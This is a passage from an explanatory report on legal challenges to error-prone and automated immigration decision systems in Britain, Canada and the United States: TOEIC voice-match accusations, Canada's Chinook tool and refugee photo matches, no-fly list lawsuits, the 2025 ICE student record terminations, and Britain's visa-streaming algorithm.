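If 40 per cent of the 58,459 tests were taken honestly and ETS wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those as fraudulent, about 230 of its 33,663 accusations were false, or 0.7 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent, about 2,300 were false, or 7 per cent.

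The share of wrong accusations can be far higher at a centre where few people cheated. If stand-ins took 20 of 1,000 tests and ETS caught them all, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would also flag about 10 honest candidates, and a third of the accusations there would be wrong. A national average is therefore a poor guide to whether an accused student from such a centre cheated.

Results varied widely between centres. The National Audit Office counted 26 centres where more than 60 per cent of tests were invalid and 33 with no invalid tests. If the software had often matched strangers' voices at random, some false matches should have appeared at almost every centre, unless those with no invalid tests had tested very few people.

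### How a correct voice match could accuse the wrong person

A voice match shows that the same person spoke in several recordings. To prove that a student cheated, the Home Office also needed to show that ETS had attached the right recording to the student's name and that the student knew about the stand-in. French told the MPs that his estimate held only if the results ETS had supplied were correct. Neither his figure nor Harrison's measures mistakes in linking recordings to people.

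Students who obtained a recording often heard someone else's voice. French said the voice was not the student's in at least eight of the ten court cases in which he had compared voices. Either a stand-in taking the test or a misfiled recording would explain the mismatch. A student who asked for the recording to clear her name could therefore receive evidence that seemed to confirm her guilt.

In 2016, three computer experts, one of them working for the Home Office, examined ETS's procedures and found the controls inadequate, according to evidence by one of the three, Peter Sommer. His evidence appears in *TOEIC Common Documents*, a collection from Bindmans, a law firm that represented students. The data files the experts saw lacked the candidates' identity numbers, which were usually taken from passports and would have allowed a cross-check. The recordings also lacked their original time,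 date and location stamps.

Some of the data were wrong. ETS's lists described about 6,000 people as British nationals, but the Home Office could not confirm that any of them were British citizens. One student told the auditors that the Home Office had accused him over a test in Leicester, although his bank records showed he was in London that day. Officials replied that he could still have used a stand-in.

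The scores provide better evidence of widespread fraud. About 92 per cent of the invalid tests had scores typical of fluent speakers, compared with 28 per cent of the tests ETS cleared. But 100 invalid speaking tests had scores too low for study in Britain, which is odd if a paid expert took them. ETS also cleared only 93 people with the highest speaking score. Excellent speakers form a larger group in other English tests, so ETS may have put some honest test-takers in the two suspect categories.

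A corrupt centre could have replaced an honest candidate's answers. The Upper Tribunal's *Varkey & Joseph* (2024) describes a method called parallel testing, in which candidates sit the test in one room while stand-ins take it in a hidden room, and the centre uploads only the stand-ins' answers. An honest candidate could pay the ordinary fee, pass and never learn of the substitution. Even perfect voice recognition would identify her test as taken by a stand-in.

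### Winning the right to a hearing in Britain

At first, many students could appeal only after leaving the country. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Muhammad Shehzad and Another*, the court accepted this arrangement in 2015 and held that judicial review was not normally available. Students abroad struggled to instruct lawyers and collect witness statements, and British courts lacked reliable video links. This put students at a particular disadvantage because their cases often depended on whether a judge believed their own account.

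Students who did get a hearing could win. In March 2016 the Upper Tribunal allowed two lead appeals, known as SM and Qadir, "without hesitation", according to Immigration Barrister's *Lead ETS/TOEIC deception appeals allowed in the Upper Tribunal*. The tribunal criticised the Home Office's witnesses for lacking expertise in voice recognition, but held that the department's general evidence was just strong enough to require an answer from the students. It accepted the answers these two gave.

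In Ahsan, decided in December 2017, the Court of Appeal held that an appeal from abroad did not adequately protect students, because they needed to give evidence in person. After that, the Home Office would usually consider a human rights claim from a student still in Britain. If it refused, the student could appeal from within Britain, and a judge could decide whether she had cheated. But the court warned that some accusations would be hard to resist. The barrister Patrick Lewis, in *Preparing and Presenting ETS Applications*, quotes the court's example of a test taken at a known "fraud factory" where the recording is not in the applicant's voice.

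### What the successful appeals reveal

By March 2019, tribunals had dealt with about 12,500 appeals by people whom the Home Office had linked to invalid or questionable results. The appellants had won about 3,600, or 40 per cent of the appeals decided at a hearing.

Most of the 3,600 successful cases were formally human rights appeals, which a judge could allow because the student now had a British child, whether or not she had cheated. The wins therefore do not show that 3,600 people were innocent. Of 28 appeals decided in May 2018, judges allowed 18, and in almost all of those the appellant had a British child or spouse.

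The Home Office analysed its reasons for losing only once, for 385 appeals up to September 2016.

| Reason the person won | Appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test legitimately | 65 | 17% |
| Cheating not proven | 219 | 57% |
| Right to private and family life | 23 | 6% |
| Other, such as procedural mistakes | 77 | 20% |

So in most of these early cases, the accusation itself had failed. The figures cannot be applied to the later wins, because the Home Office's evidence improved and family ties became more important over time. They also leave out everyone who gave up and went home. The National Audit Office found no sign that the department had used the appeals it lost to look for other wrongly classified people. The department said it investigated the issues raised in each appeal and considered the risk to innocent people very low, partly because of French's report.

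### How the tribunal came to trust the evidence

In *DK and RK* the Upper Tribunal re-examined the general evidence in far more detail. It first asked whether that evidence would prove the Home Office's case if the student offered nothing in reply, and concluded that it was "amply sufficient". In *SM and Qadir* the tribunal had found it only just enough. A judge must then weigh everything the student says and decide whether cheating is more likely than not. The burden of proof stays with the Home Office throughout, but a student who only denies cheating will very probably lose.

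The tribunal accepted that voice recognition might have a false positive rate of 1 per cent, or possibly 3, and saw no proper basis for a higher figure. It also thought the records were probably reliable, because corrupt centres had a strong incentive to credit each result to the customer who had paid for it, and ETS, which runs about 50 million tests a year, could not have kept its reputation if it regularly mixed up candidates. The tribunal considered good English a weak defence, since a fluent speaker might still cheat from lack of confidence or time.

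In this decision, the tribunal considered only one part of the MPs' report, a transcript of what the three technical experts, French, Harrison and Sommer, had told the MPs. It had ruled in 2021 that admitting the rest would breach parliamentary privilege, which restricts the use of Parliament's proceedings in court.

*Varkey & Joseph* tested the judgment against new evidence about hidden rooms. Mr Varkey, a nurse with a degree in English literature, had reached the required speaking score in every attempt at a different English test, though he had failed its reading section. In 2017 the Home Office refused him further permission to stay because of a TOEIC test from 2012. The tribunal thought parallel testing was possible but improbable, because centres had simpler ways to cheat with a candidate's help, and it found that he had acted dishonestly.

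His lawyers compared ETS's records with Horizon, the Post Office accounting software whose faults led to false accusations against people running local branches. The tribunal rejected the comparison because nobody had found a fault in ETS's systems that attached results to the wrong people. That difference is real but weaker than it seems, because the experts could not have found every fault even if they had looked in the right place. Sommer reported that by 2016 the test centres' computers were no longer available and that ETS had resisted supplying some information.

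Later judges must explain any departure from *DK and RK*. The Court of Appeal's *Amanat Hussain Chowdhury v Secretary Of State for The Home Department* (2025) concerned a Bangladeshi student who took his test in 2013. A first-level judge believed him in 2022, partly because he had asked for his recording, which the judge thought an innocent person would do. The Upper Tribunal set that decision aside in 2023 and sent the case back for a new hearing. In January 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the Upper Tribunal's ruling because the first-level judge had confused the burden of proof and ignored *DK and RK*, which left the student's case undecided nearly 12 years after his test.

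### Mass fraud and unanswerable accusations

In the government's view, these cases concern a proven mass fraud. By April 2019 courts had convicted 25 people of organising it. One criminal group in Manchester had run 2,039 tests at three colleges, and ETS had cleared none of them. On this view, an accusation based on a repeated voice is probably true, and students can still rebut it. In 2024 a tribunal accepted one man's innocent explanation for discrepancies in his results, according to One Pump Court's *BK v SSHD [2024] FTT (IAC) at Hatton Cross* (2024), a note from his barrister's chambers.

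The students' supporters argue that innocent people faced a burden of proof they could not meet. An honest candidate had no reason to keep proof of an ordinary exam. Years later, the test centre might have closed, the recording might contain a stranger's voice, and the candidate's fluent English would count for little. MPs on the TOEIC group concluded that the evidence was unsafe because nobody could reliably trace a recording to the person who sat the test.

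Both readings can be correct. If 40 per cent of tests were honest, the tribunal's range of 1 to 3 per cent would imply between about 230 and 700 false accusations, before counting any misfiled or substituted recordings. Yet each accused person, considered alone, would look very likely to be guilty. A court that decides such cases on the balance of probabilities can get nearly all of them right and still reject almost every innocent person who has only her word. More careful judges would not solve this without evidence that distinguishes the innocent from the guilty, such as a complete recording that ETS could trace to a particular desk.

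### What a student gets after winning

The Home Office's *Implementing appeals* (2026), guidance for caseworkers issued in April 2026, separates the finding on cheating from the human rights claim. For people in Britain it sets out these results:

| Cheating allegation | Human rights claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Fails | Six months' permission to stay, if cheating was the only ground for refusal |
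| Rejected | Succeeds | 30 months' permission |
| Upheld | Succeeds | 30 months' permission, on a ten-year route to settlement |
| Upheld | Fails | Must leave Britain |

Someone who had applied for permanent residence can receive it if she wins both parts of the appeal and meets all the other requirements. A person who clears her name from abroad but loses the human rights claim gets only a free application to return and must still qualify for a visa.

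A cleared student, who might otherwise have finished her degree in 2015, has six months to find a new course, and the guidance lets her change to another type of visa from within Britain. In 2019 the MPs reported that successful students usually got just 60 days.

The main instructions, the Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), also protect access to a hearing. Caseworkers may not use the cheating allegation to certify a human rights claim as clearly unfounded unless a court or tribunal has already found deception or the applicant has a criminal conviction. The published version omits several passages on how to consider cases, so applicants cannot read all the rules that officials follow.

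### Which conditions litigation supplied

Students often received poor notice of the accusation. Some learned of it from their college, and the first Home Office letter to one of them, Mohammad Mohibullah, did not mention TOEIC. Colleges initially received lists that mixed invalid and questionable results, according to a student union official, and many withdrew everyone named. In 2016 judges ruled that the Home Office had deprived students of their right to appeal by acting through colleges in this way.

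The same official estimated that only about five of the 300 students registered with the union obtained their recordings in the first eight to ten months. ETS later began to provide the recordings it had used for voice matching, but not the original files, so students still had no way to check where the recordings came from.

Litigation did the most to get students a hearing. After Ahsan, students still in Britain could generally argue their case in person before a judge who had the power to reject the accusation. The ruling came too late for many who had already left. Cost also remained an obstacle, with some students spending more than £40,000 on legal challenges.

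No court provided a timely remedy or corrected the whole system. After *DK and RK* the Home Office told Parliament that it saw no need for a major change of approach, according to Parallel Parliament, and the Upper Tribunal was still hearing these appeals in August 2025. In 2016 Sommer had proposed a cheaper solution, which was to offer everyone a properly supervised retest. This would have established within weeks whether a student met the English requirement, without asking her to explain a recording she might never have made. It could not have shown who cheated in 2012, and some fluent cheats would have passed. The Home Office instead spent an estimated £21 million on its response and recovered £1.6 million from ETS's European subsidiary, according to *English language tests for overseas students*, a parliamentary report.

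## Individual court cases in Canada and the United States

Canadian judges check only whether a visa refusal was reasonable and fairly made, a narrower role than that of Britain's tribunals, which could decide for themselves whether a student had cheated in an English test. Under Vavilov, a 2019 judgment of Canada's Supreme Court, the officer's reasons must justify the result in light of the evidence, but judges normally may not reweigh that evidence. American courts seldom review visa refusals because of the doctrine of consular non-reviewability, so the main American cases concern watchlists and people already in the country.

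### How Canadian officers use Chinook

Canada's immigration department developed Chinook, an Excel-based tool, in 2018 to handle growing numbers of applications for temporary visas and permits. It displays information from the department's case database in a more readable form. The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) describes the two modules that matter most to applicants. Module 3 shows an applicant's details, such as age and marital status, in columns, and the officer can open the application documents at the same time. Module 4 offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt to the case.

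The department says that Chinook uses no AI to make decisions, has no built-in decision-making algorithm and does not recommend a result (Karas and Asadi 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). Critics accept that it is a spreadsheet but think it can still affect decisions. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that it changes how officers see an application and may draft their reasons (Green 2026, *AI on trial*). An officer who relies on the spreadsheet's columns could miss an applicant's letter explaining a change of career.

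A separate tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, looks more like risk scoring. It scans incoming applications for patterns that algorithms have found in past files with bad outcomes, such as those of permit holders who turned out to have lied. A specialist officer decides whether to investigate a match and passes the findings to the officer handling the application. Approved "risk indicators" can also appear in Chinook. This description is from evidence that William Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches the technology, gave for the applicants in Mehrara.

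### Why attacks on the tool have failed

In Haghshenas (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that AI had made the decision through Chinook. The evidence showed that a visa officer had made it. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the officer's material, although the department denies that Chinook works this way. He held that an officer's use of AI has no bearing on whether a decision is reasonable, and he upheld the refusal. BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* treats the ruling as permission for AI to write decisions. This overstates the ruling, because Justice Brown relied on the finding that an officer had made the decision.

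Afzal Raja, a 67-year-old restaurant owner from Iran, wanted to open a Pakistani restaurant in a small Ontario town. In *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), he argued before the Federal Court that the Chinook tool produced notes on many applications in "a fraction of the time" a proper review would take. Justice Ahmed dismissed the case because Raja had no evidence that the tool had made the officer overlook anything important. The officer had wrongly written that Raja was not listed as a director of his company. The judge considered this a minor error because the documents still did not show how much of the company Raja owned.

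Later applicants tried to infer the tool's influence from the decisions. One woman pointed out that the officer had refused her whole family quickly and for similar reasons. The court replied that the family had submitted the same supporting documents, so different reasons would have been more suspicious. In Pjetracaj, decided in 2025, a man denied a visitor visa argued that the officer had handed the decision to Chinook. Nothing showed that the officer had used Chinook, and the court said an applicant needs "clear evidence" that the tool made a decision unfair or unreasonable. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, applicants may have to hire technical experts to meet this standard.

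Judges have a good reason for refusing to condemn Chinook in general, because if its use alone invalidated a decision, they would have to set aside many refusals that the evidence supported. But Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants must prove the software's effect while the department holds most of the information they would need.

### Why attacks on the reasons succeed

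Farshid Safarian, an Iranian engineer, applied to study for a business degree and was refused. According to the Federal Court's *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the officer doubted his plan partly because his employer's letter promised a promotion but did not mention a pay rise. The officer's notes were largely stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond found the reasoning illogical and set the refusal aside, though he did not object to stock phrases as such.

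He decided Khosravi in the same year. Ms Khosravi had explained that she wanted to build a hotel on her family's land in northern Iran and needed the course to learn how to run it. The officer refused her application with three stock sentences that, the Federal Court noted, often appear in such refusals. She won because these sentences did not respond to her plan. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused the error, but he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

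Fatemah Mehrara made both kinds of argument. She had a background in chemical engineering and had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it. She wanted to study management in Canada so that she could start another. The officer doubted that the course was a logical step, and thought she might not return because her son would travel with her, although her husband would stay in Iran. Justice Battista found no evidence that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgment, but he set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why these doubts outweighed her detailed account of her plans.

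Mehrara's lawyers also asked the Federal Court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that an officer has read all the evidence. The court kept the presumption but said an applicant can rebut it without seeing the officer's whole file. If an important document contradicts the result and the reasons do not address it, the judge can infer that the officer failed to consider it. An applicant can show this with her own documents and the refusal, but to challenge the software she needs records she does not have.

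This approach helps only people who gave the officer good evidence. In *Dhaliwal v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), an Indian man complained that brief, formulaic reasons dismissed his family ties outside Canada. He had told the officer nothing about his father and sister in India, so the Federal Court judge found nothing that the officer had ignored. The approach also does little for someone harmed by a risk indicator if the officer wrote careful reasons that did not mention the indicator.

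### The daily deletion of Chinook's records

Mehrara's lawyers wanted to see what Chinook had shown the officer, but the department deletes all such material daily. They asked the judge to treat the case file as incomplete because it left out the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet and any risk indicators.

Justice Battista decided that he did not need the working notes. They are temporary reminders that the final reasons replace, and he thought review would become unworkable if courts had to examine every passing thought. The case database recorded "N/A" for risk indicators, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. Apart from the working notes, everything in the spreadsheet was also in the database.

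But he warned that the missing material might matter in another case, especially one with a risk indicator, and that deleting it daily "may not reflect best practice". The principle that officials must justify their use of power would be "hollow", he wrote, if nobody had a basic understanding of how they used it. An earlier case, Ocran, raised the same problem in 2022, but the court decided the case on other grounds and left the question open, according to *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making*, a review by CILA, an association of immigration lawyers.

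The warning did not require the department to keep anything. Under current practice, an applicant with a risk indicator could learn from the database that officials had flagged her, but not exactly how Chinook had presented the flag to the officer. By the time she received the refusal and found a lawyer, the department would have deleted the spreadsheet. Courts require clear evidence of the tool's effect, but the department deletes some of the best evidence in less than a day. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn how government technology works, and recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead.

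### What an applicant gets after winning

An officer who reconsiders an application after a successful review may refuse it again. The department agreed to reconsider its refusal of a study permit for Vania Safaie, an Iranian girl, and she dropped her first court case, but a second officer also refused her. In November 2024, when she was by then 17, a judge ordered another, faster reconsideration, according to Law360 Canada's *IRCC officer failed to come to grips with Iranian girl's application*.

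Reviews can also be slow. Raja waited 14 months from refusal to judgment. The Federal Court has since tried a simplified procedure for study permits. In *Abdul Samad v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), a judge ruled in August on a refusal from May. That is much faster, but a student refused in May could still miss the start of term in September if another officer then had to decide the application again.

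These rulings required individual officers to write better reasons, but none of them made the department change Chinook. The department could encourage better reasons by rewriting the stock phrases, without making officers read more of each application.

### Undisclosed photo matches in refugee cases

Canada's border agency has tried to remove the status of several Somali refugees after deciding that they were Kenyan students who had entered the country under other names. Its main evidence was often a pair of similar photographs. The refugees suspected that face recognition software had found the match, and wanted to know how officials had searched for it.

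The Federal Court's *Barre v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022) concerned two such women. They argued that the agency had used software from Clearview AI, which collects faces from the internet. The refugee tribunal refused to make the government reveal its method, reasoning that the agency would not have used Clearview because the company had left Canada in July 2020. But as the women's lawyers pointed out, the agency had obtained the photographs in 2016 and 2017. The government had also justified its secrecy with a section of the Privacy Act about provincial policing, but later conceded that it did not apply.

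Justice Go held that the tribunal should have found out whether the agency compared the photographs with software or by eye. She also found the tribunal's own comparison inadequate. It had seen "great similarities" without saying what they were, and one woman's ears and hair were covered in one of the photographs. She set the decision aside but did not restore the women's refugee status. Another panel had to rehear their cases.

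The judge discussed both possibilities but did not decide whether the agency had used face recognition, although Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, writes in *AI Facial Recognition Technology in the Canadian Immigration System* that the judge accepted its use as a fact. The agency later told Christian that it did not use the technology in immigration enforcement.

The method matters because searching a large gallery is likely to turn up lookalikes. If software picked the student out of a million visa photographs, a tribunal that sees only the closest match will probably find the resemblance striking even if the match is false. If officials instead found the student through a shared address, the same resemblance would be much stronger evidence, because they did not pick the student for looking similar. An officer who searches thousands of photographs by hand can also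 find a misleading lookalike.

Later refugees won or lost partly because of what their lawyers had requested. In the Federal Court's *Abdulle v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the claimant's previous lawyer had never asked for the method, so the judge treated her suspicion as speculation. Her case was also weak because she admitted that she and her witness had lied at her first hearing. A refugee named Ali lost in 2024 because he had asked only for an assurance that the agency had not used face recognition, and he had received one.

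Another man, Abdiqani Ibrahim Ali, won in Federal Court in July 2024. His lawyer had repeatedly asked how the agency found and compared the photographs, and the agency replied that it had used a confidential manual technique. The tribunal considered the method irrelevant. In *Ali v. Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024), Justice Battista disagreed and held that refugees in these proceedings must be told the source of the evidence and how it was obtained. He found a lawyer's unsworn assurance that no software was involved insufficient, because Ali also needed to test the evidence for human error.

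The tribunal had also ignored Ali's account of how the faces differed, including a scar that only the student had. Ali had travelled to Kenya and obtained an official letter saying that a biometric check had found no record of him as a citizen. The tribunal rejected the letter partly because one official had written it and another had signed it. After he won in court, Ali still could not work while he waited for a new hearing, according to Hiiraan Online's *Did Canada use facial recognition software to strip this Somali refugee* (2024).

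Ali's case is the strongest Canadian ruling on disclosure, but it does not stop tribunals from judging faces themselves. In the Federal Court's *Said v. Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2025), a woman argued that the tribunal needed an expert to compare the photographs. The judge disagreed and accepted the panel's own comparison. Other evidence supported the match: both identities used the same Toronto address, and she had told her husband in text messages that she was Kenyan. Without such evidence, a panel's confidence in its own comparison would be weak evidence of a match, given how badly passport officers did in the face-matching experiments.

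In some cases, everyone knows that software made the match, but even a correct match proves only who someone is, not which legal consequences should follow. A licensing agency in British Columbia used face recognition to check Saleem Bapari's driving licence application in 2013 and correctly found that he had once claimed asylum under another name. A judge still gave him another chance to keep his citizenship, according to Unpublished's *Immigrant who came to Canada using a false identity wins another shot* (2026).

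### American lawsuits over the no-fly list

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, tried to board a flight at San Francisco airport in January 2005. Police arrested her because her name was on the no-fly list. They released her after about two hours, and she flew home the next day. The State Department then revoked her visa, and she could not return to the university.

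The cause was a form that an FBI agent filled in incorrectly in November 2004. He was supposed to tick the watchlists on which she should not appear, but he misread the instruction and did the opposite. The entry spread from the central terrorist database to linked lists used by airlines, border officers and consulates. The judge, William Alsup, compared this to a bad credit report that never goes away. Like the mistaken renewals on Canada's no-fly list, this was a human error that software then applied accurately.

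Ibrahim sued in 2006. The government argued that she had no right to sue from abroad and that a trial would expose state secrets. An appeal court revived her case in 2008, and again in 2012 because her studies had given her substantial ties to the United States. The agent discovered his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013, nearly nine years after he made it.

In January 2014 Alsup ordered the government to trace the error through all its watchlists and correct every record that relied on it. The order is one of the few to deal with how an error spreads between databases. But Alsup could not grant her a visa, and the government refused to issue her a new one. The trial did not examine whether other agents had misread the same form.

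Latif changed the redress procedure for people besides the plaintiffs. Thirteen American citizens and permanent residents, several of them military veterans, sued in 2010 after they were unable to board flights. They complained that the redress programme, DHS TRIP, would not tell them whether they were on the no-fly list or why. In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown ruled that the procedure violated their right to due process, because people could not respond to reasons they did not know. She ordered the government to give the plaintiffs notice, reasons and a chance to respond. That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

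The ruling led to the redress procedure of 2015, so the lawsuit helped many people who had never sued. The people who remained on the list challenged the government's power to withhold evidence under this procedure, but an appeal court upheld the procedure in their cases in 2019, and the lawsuit did not secure a full hearing on secret evidence.

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, was in Sudan in 2010 when he learned that he was on the No Fly List. He said that FBI agents had offered to remove him if he became an informant at his mosque in Oregon. He sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in 2016 without explaining why, and then argued that the courts had nothing left to decide. An official later declared that the government would not put him back on the list based on the information it had at the time.

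In FBI v. Fikre, decided in March 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. The government could not end the case just by removing Fikre from the list, because the declaration did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. This matters for system correction because an agency that could stop any lawsuit by fixing one person's record would never have to defend its methods. But the ruling only allowed Fikre to continue his case. After almost 11 years, no court had decided whether officials had been right to list him.

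### The student records terminated in spring 2025

In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) searched for foreign students in an FBI crime database, which includes arrests that never led to a conviction. Officials later told a court that they had checked about 1.3 million names and found about 6,400 matches, or roughly one in 200. ICE terminated more than 4,700 student records that spring, apparently most of them because of this search. Colleges use these records to confirm that a student may stay in the country. Some students also lost their permission to work.

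A database hit could identify the right person and still be a poor reason to act. Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, was charged with reckless driving in 2018. Prosecutors dropped the charge, and the database showed this too. Staff included his name on a spreadsheet of 734 students and sent it to a senior official, who replied within a day with an instruction to terminate all their records. Under the regulations, a criminal conviction ends a student's status only if the crime was violent and carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Nobody had checked whether each student met this test.

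Students filed more than 100 lawsuits within weeks. Judges in at least 23 states issued temporary orders to restore records or protect students from arrest. On 25 April 2025 government lawyers said ICE would restore the records while it wrote a new policy, and would not terminate them again solely because of the database hits. In May a judge in California barred ICE nationwide from arresting students because of the terminations while the case continued.

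| Case | Starting point | Ruling or reversal | Time taken | What the person obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Tribunal removed his refugee status, February 2023 | July 2024 | 17 months | A new hearing |
| Ibrahim | Arrest, January 2005 | January 2014 | 9 years | Correction of linked records, but no visa |
| Latif | Lawsuit, June 2010 | June 2014 | 4 years | Notice, reasons and a chance to reply |
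| Fikre | Lawsuit, 2013 | March 2024 | Almost 11 years | Permission to continue |
| Student records | Mass terminations, from late March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | About a month | Restored records |

The students had several advantages over people on a watchlist. College staff could see the terminated records and warn students within days. Because the students were in the United States, consular non-reviewability did not prevent them from suing over their records. The government did not treat the reason for the terminations as a state secret, and judges could compare it with a published regulation. Students could also show that they would soon lose a job or a degree, which judges consider when deciding whether to issue an emergency order. Restoring a record was easy once ICE agreed.

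The number of terminations also helped. A judge might have regarded a single wrong termination as a clerical mistake, but many judges saw the same unexplained action in the same month. The government had to defend its method in dozens of courts at once, and restoring everyone's records was easier. This was a system correction because it reached students who had not sued.

Restoring a student's ICE record did not restore their visa, and the State Department had separately revoked many of the students' visas. A student who went home for the summer might not have been able to return. ICE also issued new guidance in late April that listed a revoked visa as a ground for terminating a record.

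American courts apply a stricter standard when police use a match to arrest someone inside the country. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in Kentucky in 2024 after a detective allegedly relied only on face recognition to identify him as a cheque fraud suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the detective broke the law. It also does not stop border officers from questioning travellers or refusing them entry because of a match, since neither requires the evidence that police need for an arrest.

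### Who gets as far as a judge

The people in these cases had unusual help. The American Civil Liberties Union, a large campaigning organisation, represented the Latif plaintiffs. After Ibrahim won, her law firm asked the government to pay about $3.9 million in fees and expenses, and was still disputing the amount in 2019. Mehrara's side filed 1,105 pages of evidence about Chinook and related tools, but the judge ignored the parts he considered legal argument.

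Canadian judgments also leave out most disputes. Some applicants never get a judge's permission to bring their case, and the department may agree to reconsider a weak refusal before a hearing, as it did with Safaie. If the department settles cases where officers made obvious mistakes, the published rulings will make its decisions look better than they are. But lawyers may add a complaint about Chinook to a case that is weak for other reasons. So the repeated failure of these complaints does not show how often the tool leads officers to miss evidence.

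Green counted 388 Canadian decisions between 2021 and mid-2025 that mentioned AI or related terms such as facial recognition. They include trademark disputes and cases about surveillance in other countries, so the total does not measure challenges to government software. At the Immigration and Refugee Board, the count fell from 23 in 2022 to 16 in 2023 and one in 2024. Scassa suggests that officials may have changed how they use photo comparisons or started to document them better. Claimants may also have stopped raising the issue after tribunals rejected it. A search of published decisions cannot show which explanation is right, and it misses everyone who never learned that software was involved.

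## Lawsuits by organisations and the release of hidden documents

A traveller who goes to court usually wants a visa or a corrected record. An organisation can instead ask a court to stop a system for everyone, and in some countries it can do so without finding someone who knows that software misjudged them. Organisations have won several such cases since 2020, but governments have often kept or rebuilt similar tools.

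### The British visa-streaming tool

Britain's streaming tool was never completely secret. ICIBI's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a 2017 report by the borders inspectorate, explained how it worked. The tool applied a series of yes-or-no questions to each applicant's data and rated the application green, amber or red. When staff in Croydon temporarily deleted just one question, some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber.

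The rating largely determined how much time an officer could spend on an application. Croydon's daily target for visit visas was 75 decisions on green applications, 35 on amber or 25 on red. In a seven-hour day, that allowed under six minutes for a green application and about 17 for a red one. The inspectors also obtained the results for January and February 2017.

| Rating | Applications | Visas issued | Visas refused |
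|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% |

An accurate risk rating would also produce a gap between green and red, so the gap does not prove that the ratings caused refusals. To test whether they did, the Home Office would have had to give similar applications different ratings and compare the decisions. But the inspectors warned of confirmation bias, in which officers might look for evidence that supported the rating. When the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend those decisions by citing the rating.

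A later inspection found, more reassuringly, that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. The inspector was less sure that officers assessed green ones individually, because Croydon approved 99.5 per cent of them, according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*. The tool may therefore have favoured some nationalities with less scrutiny, as well as subjecting others to more.

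The Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that automatically received a red rating. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that a nationality could be added to the list if officials associated it with many "adverse events". These included overstaying and illegal work, but also visa refusals, which created a feedback loop.

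Suppose two countries each have 1,000 applicants with equally good cases. Officers refuse 10 per cent of applicants under ordinary scrutiny and 20 per cent under strict scrutiny. If only the first country is on the list for strict scrutiny, officers refuse 200 of its applicants and 100 of the second country's. When officials next review the list, the first country looks twice as risky, although the only difference was how closely officers examined the applications.

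### Withdrawal before judgment

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, began investigating the tool in 2019. EIN reported at the time that the government refused to explain it, citing an immigration exemption from freedom of information law. According to Digital Freedom Fund (2020), the two organisations took a long time to obtain details before they could make their case. The Home Office eventually confirmed in a letter to Foxglove that nationality was a factor.

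English courts generally let a campaign group seek judicial review if it has a genuine interest in the subject, so JCWI could sue without a refused applicant as claimant. It argued that the tool discriminated by race, which in British equality law includes nationality, and that the feedback loop made the tool irrational.

The Home Office had a serious defence because ministers may authorise officials to examine some nationalities more rigorously, and had done so. JCWI replied that this permission covered extra scrutiny but not a rating that influenced the decision itself. No judge ruled on these arguments. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the department would stop using the tool that week. According to Johnston's *Home Office to end use of racist algorithm for UK visa decisions*, they denied in the same letter that redesigning the tool meant accepting the allegations.

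The Home Secretary also promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments of any new system, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a note from the claimants' barristers. JCWI had also asked the court to declare the tool unlawful, according to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*. A declaration would have given later claimants a precedent, and a hearing might have exposed how the tool weighed its questions. Verfassungsblog's *Systemic Unfairness for Migrants, Asylum Seekers and Refugees in the Algorithmic Era* (2025) argues that the Home Office withdrew the tool to avoid that disclosure.

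There may also have been a more practical reason for replacing the tool. Senior managers later told inspectors that the pandemic was a good time to do it because few people were applying. The published accounts of the settlement do not mention reopening the refusals that officers had issued since 2015.

### Nationality returns to visa routing

At first the replacement did not use nationality. Staff checked whether an applicant met four conditions:

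- recent travel to Britain or Ireland, or residence in certain European countries;
- a trip costing no more than 10 per cent of annual income;
- an applicant or sponsor who had worked for the past two years;
- a planned stay of less than a month.

An application that met at least three of the conditions went to a junior officer as "non-complex", and the rest went to a more senior one. The conditions can still affect nationalities differently, since people from poor countries will find it harder to meet the first two.

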